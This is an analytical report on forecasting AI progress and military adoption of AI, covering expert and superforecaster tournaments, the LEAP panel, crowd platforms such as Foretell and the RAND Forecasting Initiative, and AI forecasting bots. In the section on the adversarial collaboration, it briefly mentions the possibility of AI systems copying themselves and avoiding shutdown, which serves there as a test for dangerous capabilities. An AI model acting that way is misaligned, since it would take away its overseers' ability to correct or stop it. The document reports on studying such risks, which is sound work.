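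Tournaments need many questions because an event with a 30 percent chance still happens three times in ten, so one question can't show whether experts or superforecasters are better. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a regularly updated set of questions for testing AI systems as forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives ForecastBench scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5. These scores are adjusted for difficulty, so they are only a rough guide to what counts as a good score on other sets of questions.

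### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They first made private forecasts, then worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

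Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that neither group's arguments materially changed the other's views in four months. Superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, while AI specialists gave 9 percent. For 2100 the figures were 75 and 87 percent, although only five AI specialists answered. The two groups therefore disagreed more about when AGI would arrive than about whether it would.

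The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
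| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Average | 9.7 percent | 24.6 percent |

If the Olympiad result were scored as a single yes-or-no question, the superforecasters would get a Brier score of 0.95 and the specialists 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

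Specialists forecast AI progress better than superforecasters did, but this may not be a reason to trust them more on the pace of AI. Specialists also expected more progress in climate technology, and there their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and climate specialists $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and climate specialists 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists in any technology tend to expect a lot of it. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

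The climate results also resemble the record of the American advisory panels, which underestimated how fast AI would improve and overestimated how fast people would use it. The AI questions were about software, while the climate questions were about equipment that companies had to build and pay for, as armed forces must with drones. Six results are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason to score forecasts of capability separately from forecasts of fielding.

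Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. Anyone who claims special insight into military AI should therefore have to show that their forecasts are more accurate than trend extrapolation.

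### Sceptics and worried experts look for tests

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. It called the project an adversarial collaboration because opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. According to a summary of the institute's report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

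Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, argued online and by video, and proposed "cruxes", the questions whose answers would change their estimates the most. Most of these questions would resolve by 2030.

In one of the report's examples of a crux, a worried expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent and thinks a certain event has a 20 percent chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, perhaps because researchers make a breakthrough in controlling AI, her estimate will fall to 6.2 percent. If it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7 percent. Weighted by their probabilities, these two estimates must average to her present one, and they do, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. If she expected either result to make her more worried, her present estimate would be too low.

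A good crux for both sides is a question whose answer would, on average, bring their estimates closer together. One of the best that participants found was whether METR or a similar group would discover dangerous abilities in AI, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would move them. The worried experts would worry somewhat less if years passed without one. By the participants' own estimates, however, the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 for a typical pair.

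The discussion also changed both groups' forecasts little. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Of the six worried participants who became less worried, three credited the growing attention of policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release, which was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. They also mostly agreed about capability. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

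People who disagree about AI's military effects could likewise agree on a date for AGI but differ by decades on what happens afterwards. The sceptics, like many defense analysts, tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought the arrival of a more intelligent species was a better precedent. However, the institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed so strongly, so ordinary defense analysts might be easier to persuade.

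### A panel that forecasts every month

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts new questions to the same people about once a month, and the institute plans to continue it for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and the first three waves.

| Group | Number | Median time per survey |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry staff, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists | 339 | 44 minutes |
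| Superforecasters | 60 | 90 minutes |
| Members of the US public | About 1,400 | 29 minutes |

Each wave has five or six questions with written rules for deciding the answer. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules. For quantities, panellists usually give three numbers, which they think the result has a 25, 50 and 75 percent chance of falling below. The institute can then separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty. In the first three waves, each accounted for about half of the total variation.

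The experts who accepted the invitation may differ from those who ignored it. About 28 percent of the expert respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 14 percent of those invited. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 8 percent of respondents but 18 percent of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave some answers more weight to correct for these differences, and the main results barely changed.

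The panel has no separate group for military officers or procurement officials. Most of its policy specialists work at 17 organisations, among them RAND, CSET, CNAS, CIGI and the Federation of American Scientists, all of which ran exercises described in earlier sections. If the panel's forecasts match the results of those exercises, some of the same people may have contributed to both.

In early results, experts expected AI to have large effects but to progress more slowly than the heads of AI companies predict. The experts also disagreed widely with one another. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of experts gave more than 81 percent, and another quarter gave less than 30 percent.

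Some forecasts already look too cautious. In the fourth wave, in late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that the model had solved five of 15 problems, so the jump was less dramatic than it sounds.

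The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the institute published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Panellists forecast whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if so, when.

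| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI before 2100 | 80 percent | 80 percent | Not given |
| Median year, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | Not given |
| Year AI does eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the experts' median answers gives roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20 percent chance by 2039. These experts expect AGI much later than IST's respondents, whose median year for a 50 percent chance of AGI was 2032, although the two definitions of AGI differ.

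The June post gives no earlier AGI date for comparison, despite its title. The question the institute repeated from the first wave asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity ranks 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The two groups are now close because the superforecasters, who had been more sceptical, moved further.

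The software forecasts may also prove too slow. During the survey, METR estimated that an Anthropic model, Mythos, could do tasks of about three hours with 80 percent success. Even if that length doubles only every seven months, AI will be able to do eight-hour tasks early in 2027, three years before the experts' median date.

The ninth wave, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), ran from 19 May to 10 June. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance, and the median superforecaster a 70 percent chance, that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Panellists most often expected this to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems.

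They also estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, assuming either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. (Critics dispute how the institute reported an earlier question about such scenarios.)

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08 percent | 1 percent |
| 2050 | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| 2100 | 2 percent | 10 percent |

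The institute says that rapid AI progress makes catastrophe about five times as likely. That is correct for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve. Optimists and pessimists both explained that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. This argument also bears on how quickly militaries field AI, though it concerns slow adaptation by regulators and hospitals as much as by armies.

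One wave of the LEAP panel covered security and geopolitics. But in the institute's main published findings from waves one to four, eight and nine, the only direct mention of armed forces concerns military systems as a cause of harm. Those findings don't include an estimate of how long a military would take to put AGI to use.

### A tournament for the military dispute

A tournament could supply that missing estimate. Earlier forecasting projects in this area include one on AI and nuclear weapons that the Institute for Security and Technology ran with the crowd platform Metaculus and described in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024). The five questions below are invented. The first four have a deadline of 31 December 2028, and the fifth runs to the end of 2030.

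| Question | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Will METR report a public AI model that does month-long software tasks with 80 percent success? | Capability pace |
| Will an AI, without human help, break into a copy of a military network that takes professional testers a week to enter? | Capability pace |
| Will at least half of the US Army's active combat brigades have planned a major training exercise with an AI agent? | Fielding pace |
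| Will US forces have used in operations any of the three models that led an agreed ranking on 1 January 2028? | Fielding pace |
| If AI can do the month-long tasks by the end of 2028, will the delay between a model's release and its first use in operations have halved since 2027? | Whether better AI shortens the delay |

The deadline in the question about month-long tasks was chosen so that people would disagree. Starting from three hours in May 2026, the length of task AI can complete would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in late 2027 if it doubled every three months and in the second half of 2029 if it doubled every seven.

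The ranking question measures time from a fixed day in January 2028, so the answer depends only on how quickly the armed forces adopt the AI that exists then. People who expect slow AI progress can therefore give the same answer as people who expect fast progress. The organisers would cancel the final question if AI could not do the month-long tasks in time.

Suppose three forecasters enter a tournament. One expects AI to improve quickly and armed forces to adopt it quickly, another expects quick improvement but slow adoption, and a third expects both to be slow. The last column shows one possible set of results.

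| | Fast AI, fast fielding | Fast AI, slow fielding | Slow AI, slow fielding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 85% | 85% | 30% | Yes |
| Network break-in | 80% | 80% | 25% | Yes |
| Half of brigades | 60% | 15% | 10% | No |
| Leading model in operations | 80% | 30% | 25% | No |
| Delay halved | 75% | 20% | 20% | No |
| Capability score | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.53 | |
| Fielding score | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.04 | |

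Each forecaster did very well on one half of the problem and very badly on the other. An overall score would make both look mediocre, with 0.33 for the one who expected everything to be fast and 0.23 for the one who expected everything to be slow.

The two sides should write the questions together, as in the adversarial collaboration, so that neither can later complain that a question missed the point. The organisers should also recruit people who buy, test and certify military systems, since IST's survey probably reached few of them. They know the most about fielding, but some could influence the outcome, so an officer who decides which software a brigade uses shouldn't win money by forecasting that decision.

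AI systems should enter these tournaments too. In a LEAP wave published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. By July the institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that the best systems were about level with superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a commercial interest in the comparison, had warned in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that many of the benchmark's questions concern weather, sports and financial data, where AI has an advantage. The objection is a good one, and a military tournament would test AI on questions with much less data.

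Secrecy is harder to deal with. If US forces used a new model in a classified operation, the organisers might wrongly record that they hadn't. The organisers could appoint judges with security clearances who publish only a yes or no, but the government would have to agree. Otherwise the tournament would measure only publicly acknowledged fielding and would tend to make armed forces look slower to adopt AI than they are.

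### Rare and distant events

Critics can object that success on questions like these is weak evidence of good judgment about whether AGI would let one state dominate another. The 2022 tournament supports this objection, because participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Identifying the best short-run forecasters would therefore not have shown whom to believe about 2100.

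Rare events make the problem worse. Suppose one analyst gives a 1 percent chance that AI will make a disarming nuclear strike possible within ten years, and another gives 10 percent. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.0001 and 0.01, both nearly perfect. The first analyst gave that outcome a 99 percent chance and the second gave it 90 percent, so it favours the lower estimate by only 1.1 to 1. It would take about 25 such decades to reach odds of 10 to 1.

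Researchers can sometimes wait decades to assess a forecast. For *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues analysed forecasts in 2022 and 2023 that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. A defense ministry can't wait that long to choose its next warship.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that existential risk offers "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". They propose adding other measures, such as how well people predict one another's judgments. LEAP similarly lets a majority of the panel decide whether AGI exists. This makes it possible to score a question that has no objective answer, but a forecaster can do well by guessing what colleagues will believe, even if those colleagues are all wrong.

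A more promising reply is that near-term results can be evidence for or against a view without showing who is the better forecaster. In the invented results above, the three "no" answers on fielding would be about 24 times as likely under the second forecaster's probabilities as under the first's. That figure assumes the questions are independent, which they aren't, since an army that is slow in one way is probably slow in others. But even a much smaller ratio would be stronger evidence than 25 years without a nuclear war started by AI.

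This works only if people with different long-run views expect different things in the near term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, are exceptions. Erdil has argued that such AI is several decades away, while Lifland expected it around 2031. According to Epoch AI, a crucial disagreement between them is over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI, so a high score may not change either's view.

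The military dispute is better suited to such tests than the dispute about extinction, because armed forces adopt new software every year and researchers can check forecasts without waiting for a catastrophe. CSET's *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* has already found measurable trends on which optimists and pessimists about the Pentagon's relationship with Silicon Valley made clearly different forecasts.

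A forecaster could still believe that armed forces will change slowly until AGI arrives and then change within months. That forecaster would give the same answers about brigades and new models in 2028 as one who expects slow change forever. The question about whether the delay halves comes closest to distinguishing the two views. If AI that can do a month's work doesn't shorten the delay, it becomes harder to believe that slightly better AI will eliminate it. Someone who expects a sudden shift could reply that month-long tasks were never the threshold, so the organisers should ask each entrant to write down their threshold before the first deadline.

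## Crowd forecasting of AI and security questions

Crowd platforms let anyone who registers make forecasts. One American platform collected more than 200,000 forecasts on technology and security from 2020 to 2026. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, launched it as Foretell, and it was called the RAND Forecasting Initiative by the time it ended. The platform did well on questions about published statistics, but several of its questions about military AI never got an answer.

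### From many answers to one number

A forecaster reads the question and the rules for deciding the answer, then enters a probability, usually with a written reason. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions*, forecasters could update as often as they liked, but only their last forecast of each day counted towards their score.

Daily scoring rewards people who are right early. Suppose a forecaster says 20 percent for 60 days and 90 percent for the next 40, and the event happens. Her average Brier score is 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.39. If she had said 90 percent from the start, it would have been 0.01.

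The platform then has to combine the forecasts. For example, if five people give 5, 10, 15, 20 and 70 percent, the platform might count the 70 percent forecast three times because it is the newest.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Median, the middle answer | 15 percent |
| Simple average | 24 percent |
| Weighted median | 20 percent |
| Weighted average | 37 percent |

The weighted average makes the most use of the fifth forecaster's estimate, which helps if he has just read an important news report. If he has misread the question, the median best limits the effect of his mistake. Metaculus' *FAQ* describes its community prediction as a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus also calculates a version that favours forecasters with good records.

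### Foretell and its successors

For Foretell, CSET first described three scenarios for how US-China tensions and the AI industry might develop by 2025. It identified near-term signs of each, then asked the crowd to forecast statistics that would reveal those signs.

Foretell's early results were encouraging. On 16 statistics, it compared the crowd's forecasts with projections of past data. The crowd was closer on nine, the projection was closer on two, and five were ties. For US trade with China in 2020, the crowd's average forecast was $510 billion, the projection was $635 billion, and the true figure was $560 billion. The crowd's overall result looks better than that of the 2022 tournament, in which forecasters did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. But the sample is small, and some questions stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters may have seen part of the data.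 CSET rechecked the questions most at risk of this using earlier forecasts and found little difference.

The project moved to the University of Maryland in 2022 under the name INFER, with seed funding from Open Philanthropy, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024). RAND took it over in February 2024 and launched it under its final name that September. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) lists several uses. One RAND team wanted forecasts of Russian propaganda's influence in Germany, and another wanted to know how soon China could make advanced chipmaking tools. A selected group of 50 "Pro" forecasters consistently beat the wider crowd in 2024.

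The platform has since shut down. The RAND Forecasting Initiative announces this on the front page of a read-only archive but gives no date or reason. The platform recorded an answer to a question on 1 July 2026, so it probably closed between then and early December.

Forecasting programmes have often struggled to become established in government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo for the administration that took office in 2025, says that attempts to bring probabilities into intelligence analysis failed largely because of internal politics. It adds that earlier government tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and resolve over those more relevant to policy. The memo suggests that the RAND platform could host a better programme. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, RAND researchers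 Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) recommend adding forecasting to analysts' existing methods.

### AI and security in the archive

The archive lists 3,433 forecasters and 409 published questions, of which the platform scored 298. Individual questions drew much smaller crowds.

| Question | Forecasters | Final crowd forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon spending on AI research contracts, second half of 2020 | 83 | 35 percent on $400–500 million | In that range |
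| Revenue of five big technology companies, second half of 2021 | 106 | 48 percent on more than $680 billion | In that range |
| State AI-enabled cyberattack disrupts infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026 | 67 | 4 percent | Did not happen |

In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research* (2020), the crowd narrowly favoured the correct range, giving a 33 percent chance to spending above $500 million. The crowd was more confident in the initiative's *What will the combined revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, and Microsoft* (2021). Both questions used published financial data, and neither measures how well the armed forces were using AI.

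The cyberattack question is more closely related to military power. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) collected 327 forecasts from 67 people over about six months. To count as a "yes", an attack had to make substantial use of AI, be attributed to a state by a credible organisation, and disrupt infrastructure in one of 19 countries. The threshold for disruption was low, since a two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million could be enough.

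The crowd's forecast of 4 percent had an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0016. But the question excluded pure espionage, such as the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to do most of the work. It also relied on reporters, companies and governments to describe an attack as "AI-enabled". If a state used AI to black out a city and investigators never discovered that it had, the answer would still be "no". The result is therefore better evidence about publicly identified attacks than about how quickly states are adopting AI for cyberwar.

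### The crowd as referee

In 2021 CSET used Foretell to examine the future of the relationship between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley, a question too broad to forecast directly. That relationship matters for fielding AI because the armed forces need commercial AI and the people who build it.

CSET first asked people with a professional interest in the subject to imagine that the relationship had turned out better or worse than they expected, and to explain why. It used these interviews to identify two measures of the relationship, contracts and access to talent, and six factors that might affect it, such as Chinese military aggression and employee protests. It turned these into 19 statistics and events, then surveyed 17 stakeholders, including Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI.

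The stakeholders disagreed widely on some questions. Their estimates of the chance of an employee protest against Pentagon work within a year ranged from 8 to 95 percent, according to *What is the Future of the U.S. Department of Defense-Silicon Valley Relationship?* (Page and Aiken, 2021).

Ten of the 17 expected the relationship to improve over five years, and seven did not. CSET compared the two groups' forecasts with those of 382 Foretell users.

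| Forecast | Expected improvement | Did not | Crowd | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue of five big technology companies, mid-2024 | $2.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion | About $1.7 trillion |
| Americans with low confidence in the military, 2024 | 28 percent | 31 percent | 31 percent | Up to 39 percent |
| Those companies' annual Pentagon contracts, mid-2024 | $1.9 billion | About $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion | Question voided |
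| US acknowledges a lethal strike by an autonomous drone within a year | 7 percent | 16 percent | 17 percent | Question voided |
| Employee protest within a year | 38 percent | 56 percent | 25 percent | At least one scoring period left unresolved |

The differences between the two groups were statistically significant for revenue, confidence and contracts. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 19 comparisons, so one of the three could easily be a fluke.

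The crowd sided with the less hopeful group on all three questions. That group was more accurate on revenue and confidence, but both groups were too optimistic, so the crowd's forecasts were still misleading as estimates of the likely outcome. The companies' reported revenue totalled about $1.7 trillion for the year to June 2024, which made the crowd's forecast about a third too high. In Gallup's 2024 poll, 61 percent of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, a smaller share than either group or the crowd expected.

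The crowd also had an advantage over the stakeholders because it could use more recent information. CSET had surveyed the stakeholders by mid-August, while the crowd could keep updating its forecasts until CSET collected them on 4 November. New data on investment in technology companies came out between those dates.

Crowd forecasts couldn't resolve some of the disagreements. Four of the ten hopeful stakeholders thought a stronger American technology sector would improve the relationship, and none of the other seven did. Forecasts of company revenue can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about what the revenue would cause. Similarly, a crowd forecast of the date of AGI wouldn't settle a disagreement between two analysts about how much AGI would speed up fielding.

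The most serious loss was the question about contracts, because stakeholders' answers to it tracked their overall expectations more closely than any other forecast did. An administrator voided the question, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the combined annual dollar amount of DoD contracts* (2021), with the explanation "Lost access to BGOV data", meaning Bloomberg Government's contract database.

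Other sources can't easily replace that database because they count different things. The question counted only money the Pentagon had committed, which came to $878 million in the year to March 2021. Gonzalez cites an estimate that military and intelligence agencies awarded Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet at least $28 billion between 2018 and 2022, or more than $5 billion a year. Quartz gives $53 billion for contract ceilings between 2019 and 2022, meaning the most that agencies could spend. Fortune (2022) reported in December that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle would share a Pentagon cloud deal worth up to $9 billion. These figures suggest business was growing faster than the crowd expected, but they don't show whether the Pentagon's commitments passed $1.4 billion or $1.9 billion in the year the question covered.

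Later events also raise doubts about what the protest question measured. Most stakeholders thought more protests would damage the relationship. Fortune (2026) reported that Google employees who objected to a Pentagon AI contract in 2026 had less influence than in 2018, partly because of layoffs. Protests could therefore increase without much effect on the Pentagon's access to AI. Anthropic's break with the Pentagon in early 2026 came from its management and would not have shown up in any of the 19 statistics and events.

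### Neural networks in nuclear command

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) and Metaculus asked Metaculus "Pros", forecasters who rank in the top 2 percent on the platform, directly about military adoption of AI. Their joint report dates from September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, so its forecasts do not show how professionals see the question after the recent advances. IST published the Pros' median forecasts without weighting them by track record, because all of the Pros had good track records.

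The main question was whether the United States or China would make a neural network an essential part of its nuclear command and control systems by the start of 2028. Possible uses included choosing targets, planning a missile's path and removing noise from signals. The Pros gave the United States a 20 percent chance and China 15 percent.

The Pros thought China was more likely than the United States to do it, because China has made AI a priority and has fewer old systems to replace. Their forecasts still put the United States ahead because Metaculus will count only what credible public sources have reported by 2038.

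| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of using a neural network this way by 2028 | 60 percent | 70 percent |
| Chance that the public finds out by 2038, if so | 35 percent | 15 percent |
| Forecast for the question | 21 percent | 10.5 percent |

Reading the last row as a forecast of fielding would greatly underestimate how fast this person expected both countries to move, and would put them in the wrong order. The published medians can't be converted back into forecasts of fielding without similar figures from the whole group. For example, a forecast of 20 percent would imply a 57 percent chance of American use if the chance of disclosure were 35 percent, but only a 29 percent chance if disclosure were 70 percent likely.

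The Pros faced a similar problem in forecasting when the United States and China would field an armed uncrewed vessel outside tests and exercises. Their median dates were September 2025 for the United States and May 2026 for China, but some suspected that both countries had already done so without any public report.

### Outcomes the public can't check

Questions about publicly visible events are much easier to resolve. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, for example, asked whether China would seize an island or reef that Taiwan held in the South China Sea and keep control for more than 24 hours, which governments and journalists would notice. No seizure occurred in the six months after CSET's case study, so the crowd's forecast of 8 percent was better than the stakeholders' 16 percent, although one outcome is weak evidence of who forecasts better.

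Questions about autonomous weapons are harder to settle, because an observer who sees a drone strike can't see whether a person chose the target. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2021), the rules required the drone to select and attack a person without human intervention, and someone with authority had to confirm it. The question's background notes cite a United Nations report that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone attacked people in Libya, but it was unclear whether the drone was operating autonomously at the time. Requiring an official statement avoids that dispute, but the answer then depends partly on how open the Pentagon is. An administrator later voided the question without giving a reason.

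A question can also miss military change because of what it counts. The IST project asked whether American and Chinese forces would clash at sea or in the air by 2028, counting only clashes in which military personnel died. The Pros gave this a 19 percent chance. The forecasters pointed out that wider use of drones made such a clash less likely, because shooting down a drone kills nobody. The question could resolve "no" even if both navies replaced their patrol aircraft with drones and destroyed each other's every week.

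Questions about civilian AI can also be hard to resolve. Open Philanthropy reports that only 69 of 111 questions about AI progress that it commissioned from Metaculus in 2019 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, though some of the rest weren't due yet. But a dispute over a published benchmark can usually be settled by checking it, whereas the evidence on a nuclear command system may stay secret for decades.

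Organisers can replace a secret outcome with a public one, such as a budget line or an announced contract. Forecasts can then be scored, but the public outcome is a less direct measure of military strength. The Pentagon might announce ten AI contracts and use none of the resulting systems well, or it might use a system very effectively without mentioning it.

### AI forecasters join the crowd

AI systems can now forecast almost as accurately as the best human forecasters. Metaculus compared the two on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

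Bots make it practical to forecast large sets of questions. Few people will spend an evening estimating how many US Army brigades will train with an AI agent, but a bot can forecast that and a thousand related questions every day. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, describe a system that also writes the questions and works out the answers. They wanted to go beyond the recurring data, such as weather and share prices, that earlier automated question sets relied on.

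Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and AI systems together, and includes the AI systems' explanations. An officer who disagrees with an AI forecast of when a military system will be fielded could check whether the explanation left out, for example, the time needed for safety certification.

But adding more bots may not make a crowd much wiser. Averaging works because people's mistakes partly cancel out, and bots built on similar models may make the same mistakes. If *N* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is *ρ*, the average of their forecasts has an error variance of

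σ² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*)

where σ² is the variance for one forecaster. With a correlation of 0.8, averaging 100 bots leaves 80 percent of the original variance. With a correlation of 0.3, averaging just ten people leaves 37 percent. These correlations are invented, but they show why a platform might still want procurement officers and engineers in the crowd even if each one is no better than a bot. The officers may also know things about their own programmes that no bot can find online.

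Even a better AI forecaster can't find out from public sources whether a neural network is helping to plan missile paths, because that information is secret. INFER's founders had hoped to expand to classified government sites. On those sites, officials could show AI forecasters the relevant records and score their forecasts within months, long before 2038, though the public would probably never see the results.

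## How conditions and wording change the answers

The Metaculus forecasters who considered neural networks in nuclear command had to combine the probability that a country would use one with the probability that the public would find out. Forecasts about AGI and military power also combine several probabilities, so people can give the same final number while disagreeing about each of those probabilities.

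### The same forecast from opposite views

Suppose a survey asks for the chance that one country will gain a clear military lead over all its rivals by 2040. If "effect" stands for that lead and "AGI" for AGI by 2040, a consistent answer follows the relation

P(effect) = P(effect given AGI) × P(AGI) + P(effect given no AGI) × P(no AGI)

Two invented analysts show what the total can hide.

| | Cyber analyst | Naval analyst |
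|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2040 | 25% | 50% |
| Chance of a clear lead with AGI | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of a clear lead without AGI | 10% | 40% |
| Overall forecast | 30% | 30% |

The cyber analyst thinks AGI would let the first country to build it disable its rivals' defenses. The naval analyst thinks AGI would spread within months and help weaker countries catch up. Without AGI, the naval analyst expects the country with the most shipyards to slowly pull ahead. If a company built AGI tomorrow, the cyber analyst's forecast would rise to 90 percent and the naval analyst's would fall to 20 percent.

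A conditional question ("If AGI exists by 2040, what is the chance of a clear lead?") would reveal the disagreement. But the gap between a person's answers with and without AGI would be partly due to other factors, because a world that gets AGI by 2040 probably also has more investment in technology, and perhaps a fiercer rivalry between the United States and China. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar warning about its comparison of economic forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress.

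### When respondents reject the premise

Someone who thinks AGI by 2040 is close to impossible may skip a question that is conditional on it, imagine a much weaker AI, or ignore the "if" and give an overall forecast. Organisers can count the skipped questions, but they can't distinguish the other two kinds of answer from those of people who answered the question as asked.

Suppose every respondent puts the chance of AGI at 20 percent, and the chance of a clear lead at 80 percent with AGI and 10 percent without it. When asked how likely a clear lead is if AGI arrives, they should all answer 80 percent. Their overall forecast of a clear lead is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 10, or 24 percent. If 30 percent of them mistakenly give this overall forecast instead, the group average is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 24, or about 63 percent, which is 17 points too low even though all the respondents hold the same views.

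The average drops further if the people who ignore the condition are also the ones who find AGI least likely, which seems probable. If those 30 percent put the chance of AGI at only 5 percent, the average falls to 60. The median stays at 80 in both cases because more than half of the group answered correctly. That is a good reason to publish medians, although the median would also move somewhat in a real group, where views vary.

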